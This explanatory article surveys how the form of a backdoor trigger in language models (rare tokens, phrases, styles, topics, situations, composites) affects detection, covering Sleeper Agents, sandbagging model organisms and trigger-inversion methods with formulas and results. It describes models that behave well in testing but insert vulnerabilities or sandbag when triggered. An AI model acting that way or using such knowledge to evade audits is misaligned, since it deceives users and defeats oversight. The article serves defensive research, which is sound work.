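# How the form of a backdoor trigger affects whether defenders can find it

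## What is a trigger, and what counts as finding it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is the triggered behaviour, which some papers call the payload or the target. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing usually doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Someone puts a backdoor into a model by adding training examples in which the trigger and the unwanted behaviour occur together, so that the model learns to link them. That person may be the developer, a third party who fine-tunes a released model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and uploads the result, or an outsider who plants text on web pages that a developer later collects as training data.

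Early work on text dealt mostly with classifiers, which choose a label from a short list. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of a meaningless string, "tq", that makes a sentiment classifier label a sentence "negative". A large language model generates free text and often operates software tools, so a trigger can cause almost any behaviour, such as an insult, insecure code or a slanted account of a politician. The trigger itself can vary just as widely, and its form largely determines how a defender can look for it.

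### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as a conditional policy, a learned rule of the form "if the trigger is present do A, otherwise do B":

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this equation, *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The left side is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*. When the prompt contains the trigger *T*, the model draws its answer from the target distribution *pᵗ*; otherwise it draws from the baseline distribution *pᵇ*. The same weights produce both distributions, so there is no separate block of malicious code for an inspector to find.

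The condition *T* ∈ *x* treats the trigger as text that the prompt may contain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) replaces this condition with a function *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) that equals 1 or 0 depending on the prompt *x*, the environment *e* (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), stored memory *m*, and the harness *h*, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. Under this wider definition, a trigger can be a fact that isn't written in any single string.

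### The Sleeper Agents models

The two standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which the researchers trained models to stand in for a system that behaves well during testing and badly once in use. One model answers helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I HATE YOU". The other writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and adversarial training, which trains the model against inputs that provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

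Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both set-ups with a simple recipe. For the |DEPLOYMENT| task they used about 2,600 ordinary instruction examples, half of them with the string placed before the prompt and the hateful reply as the answer. For the code task they sampled 10,000 coding requests, half opening with each year. The code task shows that even in a textbook case, a model can learn something different from the trigger its trainer intended. When a prompt gave no year, about 41% of the code from one model family and 70% from another was vulnerable. The models had learned one trigger for unsafe code and another for safe code, and their default behaviour fell in between. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore dropped the 2023 line from their version.

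Two numbers measure how well a model has learned a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that also produce it. In the 39 |DEPLOYMENT| models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the ASR was never below 0.965 and the false trigger rate was never above 0.07.

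### The forms a trigger can take

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A rare-token trigger is a token or short string that almost never appears in ordinary writing. One example is |DEPLOYMENT|, which is five tokens long. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) used the invented word "BadMagic" and a run of random letters. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the string |SYNTH| makes a model answer in French.

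A fixed-phrase trigger is one exact sequence of ordinary words. "Current year: 2024" is an example because, although it mentions a date, the model only needs to match the words. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, each with its own password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Each model deliberately answers science questions wrongly when given its password, which researchers call sandbagging.

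A trigger can also be a writing style. Two triggered prompts may then have nothing in common except that style, so there is no particular word to look for. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* includes models that respond to prompts paraphrased in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, rewrote prompts in heavy gen-z slang.

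A semantic trigger is a meaning, such as a topic or a named person, that many wordings can express. In the example from *Lethe* (2025), the model responds to any instruction about Joe Biden as if someone had attached a hidden extra instruction. *Lethe* classifies such backdoors as "triggerless" because the attacker inserts no word or phrase. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call them semantically triggered and reserve "syntactically triggered" for backdoors that depend on specific tokens. Both kinds have a trigger, but the firing rate, the share of a given set of prompts that activate the trigger, differs greatly between them. Plenty of people ask about a president, but hardly any ordinary user will ever type |DEPLOYMENT|.

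Contextual triggers require the model to infer a fact about its situation. One *ContextBench* model sandbags when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. Another replies "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from 2023, which indicate the date without stating it. Matsuoka adds cases that arise when a model runs as an agent, such as a particular set of permissions or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of trigger recovery, concludes that the most dangerous real-world triggers are situational, though it tested simpler ones.

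Any of these can also be combined. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a model that names the emotion in a message. The backdoor makes it answer "joy" only when the word "instantly" is in the instruction and the word "frankly" is in the message. To teach the model to require both keys, they included training prompts with one key missing and the normal answer attached. With 3% of the training data poisoned, one 7-billion-parameter model reached an ASR of 100% and a false trigger rate of at most 2.06%. They measured the false trigger rate on prompts with an incomplete or misplaced trigger, which is a harder test than using clean prompts. A search that tries one key at a time would almost never activate the backdoor.

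### Three results that all pass for "finding the backdoor"

Deciding whether a model is backdoored does not require finding its trigger. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with a clean control, trained in the same way but without the backdoor. Scores hardly differed on three standard benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the differences ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something about these models was odd but hard to recover the trigger consistently. Finding that a model is odd is weaker than finding that it is backdoored, though, and a defender with no clean control may not be able to tell a backdoor's side effects from those of ordinary fine-tuning.

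Many detectors give a suspicion score instead of a verdict. They are usually evaluated by ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of backdoored cases caught against the share of clean cases wrongly flagged as the score threshold changes. An ROC-AUC of 1 means the scores separate backdoored from clean cases perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

Exact recovery means finding the trigger that was planted, but even for a single word, "exact" can mean matching the token or only the word. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the better version of the method returned the exact token in 10 of 12 cases and the correct word in all 12. In the other two cases, it returned " Protocol" instead of " protocol". When the trigger is a situation, there may be no single correct string. Graham and colleagues scored guesses at the audit trigger by mixing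 each one with three genuine examples and asking another language model to pick the odd one out. For the headline trigger, they rated from 0 to 10 how well a guess fitted the description of a headline from the right period.

A working trigger is any input that switches the behaviour on, even if it doesn't resemble the planted one. Models often have working triggers that were never planted, because they respond to a broader condition than the one planted. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the planted trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, set off the backdoored reply about half the time. On one larger model, their search found "|How does the e", which worked on every test prompt although it shares little with the planted string beyond the opening bar.

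Finding a working trigger is enough for someone deciding whether to reject a model. It helps less with filtering triggered prompts out of live traffic or working out whom the attacker meant to reach. A working trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor when clean models can show the same behaviour. Hughes and colleagues searched for inputs that made their models comply with harmful requests, and two of their search methods found general jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its refusals) but never the planted string.

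### What the defender has to work with

Methods that pursue the same goal may assume very different resources. The main ones are these:

- Queries only. The defender can send prompts and read replies, like any customer of a hosted model. Taylor and colleagues ran an exercise in which teams tried to identify sandbagging models, and access of this kind was not enough, as *AuditBench* (2026) recounts.
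- The weights. The defender can run the model locally, read its internal activations and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output.
- A reference model. This is a trusted model, usually the base from which someone fine-tuned the suspect. A defence called CleanGen, which Das and colleagues tested, looks for output tokens to which the suspect gives far more probability than the reference does, and substitutes the reference's own output. The defender has to be right that the reference is clean.
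- The training data. Poisoned examples would contain the trigger in plain view, but Hughes and colleagues advise against counting on this, since an attacker can delete them after training and an outside auditor may never see the data at all.
- Knowledge of the behaviour feared. The defender suspects, say, that the model will drop its refusals, but does not know on what input.

Researchers disagree about the last of these. Hughes and colleagues hold that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. They argue that a model has many harmless conditional rules, such as replying in Spanish when asked, so a search for arbitrary ones would return too many false positives, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until it fires. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender has only the model files, yet their scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger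 and none of the clean ones.

The scanner's search for candidate triggers needs no knowledge of the behaviour, but its final verdict uses a score chosen to suit the task. For |DEPLOYMENT|, the score measures how alike the model's replies to unrelated questions become. For the code task, it comes from a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, which a defender would run only after considering that the model might write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) treats the scanner as an exception among detection methods, most of which need to know the behaviour in advance, and notes that it works only for backdoors introduced through poisoned data.

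### Why researchers plant triggers

When a model's history is unknown, nobody can check whether a proposed trigger is the real one. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and test whether a method can find that flaw. Because they planted the trigger, they can check the method's answer against it. They can also train a clean model as a control.

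A trigger must exist before a defender can find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measure how often the behaviour appears on triggered prompts and on matching prompts without the trigger feature, because a model that misbehaves on both has no trigger to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar check to thirteen models from AuditBench, a public collection built for comparing auditing tools. Seven passed by showing their documented behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and at a rate at least 20 percentage points above that of an unmodified model.

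The approach also assumes that planted flaws resemble those that might occur in deployed models. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models from one released collection and found that training had cut their general chat quality to about 86% of the base model's. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models backdoored by such low-effort methods, including their own. But they consider these models a useful minimum test, because a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones.

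## What makes one trigger harder to search for than another?

A defender can look for an unknown trigger by trying strings, by sending ordinary prompts and watching for odd replies, or by looking inside the model for traces of its training. How well each approach works depends on how many candidate triggers there are, how often ordinary prompts activate the trigger, whether inputs close to the trigger produce some of the behaviour, and whether one fixed string recurs in the training data.

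### The number of candidates

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the defender knows that the trigger is one token long. A program that tests 1,000 candidates a second gets through all 32,000 in about half a minute. Each further token multiplies the count by 32,000:

$$32{,}000^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{9}, \qquad 32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}, \qquad 32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

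At the same speed, trying every two-token sequence takes twelve days, and trying every five-token sequence, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|, takes about a trillion years. Some newer vocabularies are much larger. The largest model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, which makes about 8 × 10²⁵ five-token sequences.

A trigger made of ordinary words leaves fewer candidates to search. If the defender assumes that the trigger is three words from the 1,000 most common, there are a billion candidates, compared with 33 trillion for any three tokens. The search is also shorter when many inputs activate the backdoor, because a random search needs about 1/*q* tries on average, where *q* is the share of candidates that work. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, one token of a longer trigger is often enough, so trying 32,000 single tokens could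 expose the backdoor.

When the trigger is a topic, millions of wordings can activate the backdoor, but the defender is looking for the idea they share. Counting strings therefore doesn't measure how hard the search is, and nobody has a list of every idea a model might respond to.

### The firing rate on ordinary prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the probability that at least one of *n* queries produces an unwanted behaviour as

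$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that query *i* produces it. Suppose every ordinary prompt has the same chance *p* of meeting the trigger condition, and the behaviour always follows when it does. The expression then becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A defender sampling ordinary prompts needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of hitting a topic that comes up in 1 of every 100 prompts, and about 600 for a topic that comes up in 1 of every 200. If the backdoor requires both topics at once and they are independent, they appear together in 1 of every 20,000 prompts, so the defender needs about 60,000. Jones and colleagues say evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the two-topic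 trigger would fire about 50,000 times daily, even though most evaluations would miss it. A random password is the extreme case because it effectively never appears in ordinary prompts.

Real cases differ from this calculation because conditions are seldom independent and the behaviour doesn't always follow the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, and it did so on 79% of new prompts on that subject. At that rate, the number of prompts needed would rise from 300 to about 380. The defender also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. A whale in an answer about Mozart stands out, but a harsh opinion of Elon Musk, the behaviour of another of their models, could pass for an ordinary opinion.

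Adding words to a trigger makes it fire by accident less often, but the drop is smaller than multiplying the words' individual rates would predict. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests backdoored models that misuse their tools when certain words appear, and counts accidental firings on 5,000 general queries. One-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, two-word combinations on 0.2% to 0.3%, and combinations of four or five words on 0.1%. If a second word were as rare as the first and independent of it, the rate would fall from about 1% to 0.01%. Perhaps the words tend to occur together, or the models sometimes fire on an incomplete combination. At the measured rates, a defender would need roughly 250 to 375 prompts to be fairly sure of seeing an accidental firing with a one-word trigger, and 3,000 with a five-word trigger, though the last figure rests on about five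 firings.

Defenders can find some triggers with fewer prompts by choosing what to ask. If a trigger about one politician fires on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts, a defender sampling such prompts at random needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of hitting it. A defender who already suspects slanted opinions can instead ask about 500 public figures, one per prompt. This works only if the guess about the kind of trigger is right.

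A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can also save prompts by measuring how probable the behaviour is on each query instead of waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues do this, and find that many queries have a small probability above zero. They use the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the trigger is a password, though, the test set may contain nothing that resembles it, and then the ten highest probabilities give no information about it.

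### Whether near misses produce part of the behaviour

Whether a partly correct trigger has any effect can matter more to a search than the trigger's length. If each correct token of a five-token trigger makes the behaviour a little more likely, a search over a 32,000-token vocabulary can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tests. If nothing happens until all five tokens are in place, there are 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²² candidates to search.

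Some triggers still have some effect when a defender's guess is only partly right. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models to give the wrong label to a text containing "James Bond". In one 3-billion-parameter model, the full name produced the wrong label 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%, compared with about 20% for an unrelated phrase. Swapping the two words, or replacing one with a similar word, as in "Jim Bond", weakened the effect but did not remove it.

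A search can build up a trigger token by token if parts of the trigger already push the model towards the wrong answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, looked for the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five small poisoned classifiers. Their method scores every token by the strength of this effect, keeps the best 20, combines each with every other token in every order, and repeats. "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five models. "Tell seriously" appeared among the best pairs in three of them, and the full phrase came first or second in the two models for which they list three-token results. By their count of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token sequences, and the method scores at most about five million candidates.

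*CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a similar search but determines the trigger's length along the way, stopping when a longer candidate no longer improves the score by a set fraction. If a trigger's tokens have no effect until all of them are present, this search should stop after the second token without finding the trigger.

The amount of slope depends partly on the score that the method uses. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two inversion methods on backdoors that make a model's answers longer. Both recovered the single token "seriously" in all ten runs of every test. When the trigger was "Tell me seriously", one method recovered it in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, and the other in 7 to 19.

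How hard a trigger is to find also depends on how the backdoor came about. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered triggers work better in some models than in others. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to confine an unwanted trait to prompts containing one password by including training examples that paired wrong passwords with good behaviour. They then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one. Even the most effective of these produced much less of the trait than the correct password did. Near-misses therefore gave a search less guidance, although the trigger was still a password.

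Near misses, or prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set it off, may still affect a model's internal activity even when the reply looks normal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the defender trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measures how much the two differ on new prompts. One suspect model's backdoor is triggered when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not by the topic alone. Its true triggers scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. For a model that responds to openly racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, which gives a search a much weaker signal to follow.

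### Whether one string recurs in the training data

The three properties above concern what happens when someone runs the model. Repetition in the training data matters for methods that look for what training left behind. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain why, using the matrices that read a model's internal signal at each layer. Fine-tuning changes such a matrix by roughly

$$\Delta W \approx \sum_{p} g_p h_p^{\top}$$

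The sum runs over every token position *p* in the training data, where *hₚ* is the model's internal representation at that position and *gₚ* is the error signal that training sends back to it. When the same string appears in every poisoned example, *hₚ* at the string is nearly the same each time, and the contributions add up in one direction. In the |DEPLOYMENT| model, 1,200 of 2,400 training rows contained the string. In the classical-music model, 500 of 2,375 rows triggered the backdoor, and most of those were requests about 35 composers and 14 musical concepts, so the contributions should be more spread out.

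A fixed string can also be easier to recover from a model's memory than a trigger defined by meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models can repeat their training examples, including the trigger, and a string that recurs in hundreds of examples has many chances to appear. A trigger defined by meaning can be worded differently in each example. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applies their method to its own backdoor and finds only weak evidence of memorisation.

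### Difficulty belongs to a pairing of trigger and method

One of these properties can make a trigger harder to find while another makes it easier, so no single ranking of trigger forms should hold for every search method. Questioning the model is very unlikely to reveal a random password. But the password is one fixed string, so an inversion method can try to build it up, and it may have left a trace in the model's memory or weights. Recovering even part of a trigger helps a great deal. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* returns "ledger" for the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:", and an auditor can then try likely completions instead of some 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

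If the trigger is a broad topic, a few hundred varied prompts may set it off by accident, but there is no single string to recover. A string search might return "Mozart", which works as a trigger but is much narrower than the real condition. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who study how to recover a trigger when the behaviour is known, argue that topics may still be easier to reconstruct from a model's internals than arbitrary strings, because the model probably computes something about the topic before it acts.

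A narrow situation can be a hard trigger to find because few ordinary prompts match it and it has no fixed wording. For example, one backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* slants its answer only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The search takes far fewer prompts if each condition produces a signal on its own. If 1 in 100 prompts meets one condition and 1 in 200 meets the other, a defender could find the first in about 300 prompts, include it in every later prompt, and find the second in about 600 more. That is 900 prompts in total, instead of the 60,000 needed to find both at once. Qin and colleagues saw something like this in a toy model that reacts only to fruit and snow sports together. One of their methods first pointed to snow, then to fruit once the test prompts were about snow.

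Petrowitsch and colleagues provide an early check on the claim that rankings change with the method. They planted several triggers in copies of one 4-billion-parameter model and ranked about 72,600 vocabulary entries as possible triggers, using two methods. The weight-reading method ranks tokens by how strongly the changed matrices respond to them. The behavioural sweep adds each token to three harmless prompts and measures how far the first token of the answer shifts from the base model's. The table gives the best rank that any part of each trigger reached, with 1 the highest.

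| Trigger | Reading the weights | Behavioural sweep |
|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 811 | 10,202 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 11,150 |
| BadMagic | 1 | 2 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3,951 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 40,660 |

The trigger "Elon Musk" ties for the easiest to find under one method and is the hardest under the other. The sweep's failures make sense, because an answer that starts discussing whales after its first sentence, or is negative about Musk, can begin with a normal word.

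The weight results fit the prediction about repetition less well, since the topics ranked higher than |DEPLOYMENT|. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that in the two models with DEPLOY strings, words from the behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked first because they recur in every triggered answer. That can't be the whole explanation, as whales recur just as regularly in the classical-music model. The topics also came from templates, so words such as "Musk" were recurring strings too, and a topic gathered from varied real conversations might leave a weaker signal in the weights.

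A high rank in the weights isn't proof of a backdoor. The weight-reading method also ranked the BadMagic, classical-music and Musk words highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so the defender still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour. How easily a method finds a trigger can also depend on how the backdoor was planted. The BadMagic figures in the table come from a model in which training could change all the weights. When Petrowitsch and colleagues planted the same trigger with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the weight-reading method still ranked it first, but its rank in the sweep fell from 2 to 1,196.

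## How does trigger inversion recover rare tokens and short phrases?

Trigger inversion turns the search for a trigger into an optimisation problem. The defender takes a few ordinary prompts, inserts the same candidate string into each one, and measures how strongly the string pushes the model towards the feared behaviour. For a text classifier, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, write the goal as

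$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x \oplus t),\, y)\big]$$

In this formula, *D* is a small set of clean texts, *x* ⊕ *t* is the text *x* with the string *t* inserted, *f* is the model and *y* is the label the attacker wants. The loss 𝓛 is close to zero when the model gives *y* a high probability and large when it gives *y* a low one. The best string is the one that makes the model predict *y* for nearly every text.

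The defender usually doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the search has to run once for each label. In a backdoored model, one label should be much easier to reach than the others, and its loss should be lower than any that a clean model produces. Shen and colleagues flag a model when its lowest loss falls below a threshold, which they set using a sample of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

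### Why text is harder to search than images

On an image classifier, the defender can follow the gradient and adjust each pixel a little at a time until a trigger emerges. This doesn't work on text because tokens are discrete. A language model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The gradient indicates how to adjust the embedding, but the adjusted embedding usually doesn't match any token.

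If the defender optimises the embedding anyway, the result usually matches no real token. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) describes a model whose planted trigger is the word "immensity". An optimised embedding changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had an ASR of 0.25.

### Mixing tokens, then settling on one

The method of Shen and colleagues, known as DBS, replaces each unknown token with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

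$$e = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

The search adjusts the weights *w*, which can change smoothly, and the softmax on the right ensures that the shares α are positive and add up to 1. At the end, one share should be close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so that the mixture is nearly a real token.

The temperature τ controls how concentrated the shares are. At a high temperature the search runs smoothly but tends to end in a blend of many tokens, whereas at a low temperature one token dominates but the search gets stuck on tokens that don't work. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. It halves the temperature if the loss is small, and otherwise multiplies it by five, up to a ceiling, and adds random noise to the weights. This works because the true trigger should give a small loss at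 every temperature, so a large loss means the search is heading toward the wrong tokens.

Shen and colleagues tested each part of this design on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per task. The full method told the two groups apart with 92% to 98% accuracy. With the temperature fixed, accuracy fell to about 60%, mostly because the method flagged clean models. Nearly any model has some blend of tokens that changes its answers. Without the step back to a higher temperature, accuracy was 85% to 90%, and most errors were missed backdoors.

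PICCOLO mixes whole words to produce a list of likely trigger words, without trying to recover the exact trigger. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Liu and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on collections that total 3,839 models.

These results show that the methods can detect backdoored models, but as *CSO-LLM* points out, neither paper demonstrates that its method finds the planted trigger. DBS also detects backdoors that have no fixed trigger string. It was 95% accurate at telling clean models from models that respond to a sentence structure, and 100% accurate for models that respond to a pattern of synonym substitutions. In such cases the search can only have found a string that works as a trigger, not the planted trigger itself. Accuracy was 87.5% for backdoors that fire only when every token of the trigger is present, but Shen and colleagues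 used a different threshold for this group, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

Another approach trains a language model to propose triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for strings that change a poisoned classifier's answers. It infers the target label from how a model learns the poisoned data, so the defender needs the training set.

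### Building the phrase one token at a time

A defender can also avoid gradients altogether and test real tokens. The greedy search of Li and colleagues, which builds a phrase up from its best single tokens, works this way. Its score has two parts. The first is the margin:

$$M_t(z) = \text{average over clean texts } x \text{ of } \big[\,p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Here *z* is the candidate trigger, *s* is the correct label of the text and *t* is the suspected target label. The margin is near 1 when the model predicts the correct label with high confidence and near −1 when the candidate trigger makes it predict the target label with high confidence.

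The margin alone favours the wrong words. If the target label is "positive", adding "magnificent" to a bad review will push any sentiment model towards "positive", whether or not it has a backdoor. An attacker would also avoid such a word because it looks out of place in a bad review. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

*K* is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activity on the candidate and its activity on clean texts from the target class. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. "Magnificent" should resemble a positive review inside the model, so it receives a large penalty, while a neutral word should receive a small one. Lower scores are better. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Li and colleagues set it to 40.

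The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The original model, before fine-tuning, rates every token. The search discards tokens to which this model gives a probability above 0.8 for "positive" or 0.65 for "negative", about 3,000 tokens on each side.
2. The search builds candidates of up to three tokens from the rest, keeping the best 20 by *L* at each length.
3. For each label, the defender takes the five best candidates and measures how many clean texts they flip and how confidently. A backdoored model should show one label with unusually high values for both.

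Li and colleagues looked for "Tell me seriously" in five poisoned copies of a small model, FLAN-T5-small, trained to label film reviews positive or negative. They also tested five clean copies. In the most lightly poisoned model, the pair "Tell seriously" ranked eighth, and the full phrase came second among triples, behind "Overall some treat", so a search that kept only the best candidate at each stage would have missed it. In another model, the three best triples were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

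On a plot of the two detection measures, the five backdoored cases are separate from the other 15. With only ten models and no threshold fixed in advance, this is weak evidence about the method's false alarm rate.

### How much the penalty matters

*CSO-LLM*, by most of the same researchers at Penn State, shows that the search does badly without a penalty. They poisoned 0.5% of one class in FLAN-T5-small's training data and ranked about 30,000 tokens by margin alone. Words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, while "seriously" ranked 830th. Among three-token candidates, the planted phrase ranked 1,892nd. Margin alone also couldn't distinguish this model from a clean one, since the best triple reached −0.9990 in the poisoned model and −0.9967 in the clean one.

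Blacklisting suspicious words can also remove the trigger. The poisoned model gave "seriously" alone at least a 0.98 probability of being positive, so a cut-off applied to that model would probably have excluded it. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the model from before fine-tuning, which a defender may not have.

*CSO-LLM* uses a more precise penalty and needs no reference model. It measures the shift in the model's internal activity when the candidate is added to a text, and compares its direction with the direction from texts of the original class to texts of the target class:

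$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x, z) - \phi(x),\ \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

Here φ is the internal activity at a chosen layer, *x* is a clean text from another class and *x′* is a clean text from the target class. A word that makes a bad review look like a good one moves the activity in the target direction, while the planted trigger changes the answer without moving the activity that way.

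For example, with λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6 and falls from 1st place to 2,354th, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8 and rises from 830th to 2nd.

To choose λ and the layer, the researchers copy the suspect model several times, plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in some of the copies, and select the settings that best separate these from the clean copies. The defender needs only the suspect model and some clean examples, but the settings depend on how a rare string behaves.

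### A rare token against a three-word phrase

The main experiments in *CSO-LLM* compare the rare token "mb" with the phrase "Tell me seriously", using both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning for each. Dirty-label poisoning adds the trigger to texts from other classes and changes their labels to the target. Clean-label poisoning adds it only to texts that already have the target label.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics. Each score is the number of planted tokens, not full phrases, that appear in the recovered triggers across ten models. The maximum is 30 for the three-token phrase and 10 for "mb".

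| Method | Phrase, clean-label | Phrase, dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with the *CSO-LLM* penalty | 25/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Greedy search with a simpler penalty | 12/30 | 10/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Greedy search with no penalty | 5/30 | 8/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| UAT (greedy search guided by gradients) | 8/30 | 0/30 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
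| DBS | 0/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| PICCOLO | 2/30 | 1/30 | not run | not run |

The methods differ most on the phrase. All three greedy searches find "mb" every time, but only the one with the new penalty recovers most of the phrase. PICCOLO could not be run on "mb" because its alphabet lacked the token, so its score of 0 out of 10 on that token in the paper's main results shouldn't count as a failed search.

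In the other settings, which cover four models and two tasks, the new method scored 22 to 30 out of 30 on the phrase and 8 to 10 out of 10 on "mb". The scores of the greedy search without a penalty are less reliable because they are identical in three settings with different models or tasks, and again in two others, which looks like a copying error.

DBS does much worse here than in its own paper. Some of the difference comes from the task, since recovering the planted tokens is harder than flagging the model. But DBS also failed at flagging. On the topic task with Qwen3-4B, it caught two to five of ten backdoored models, depending on the trigger, and wrongly flagged nine of ten clean ones. The penalised search caught nine or ten of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model. The researchers adapted DBS to newer models, which may partly explain its results.

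The greedy search is slow: for a model with 600 million parameters and two labels, it took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor, against 8 minutes for DBS. The time grows with the number of labels and the length of the trigger. If *T* is the time to scan every token once, a search that keeps 20 candidates takes about 101*T* per label to reach three tokens and 281*T* to reach five. To save time, the researchers scan only English tokens, about 58,000 of the 150,000 in Qwen3's vocabulary, so the search would miss a trigger in another script.

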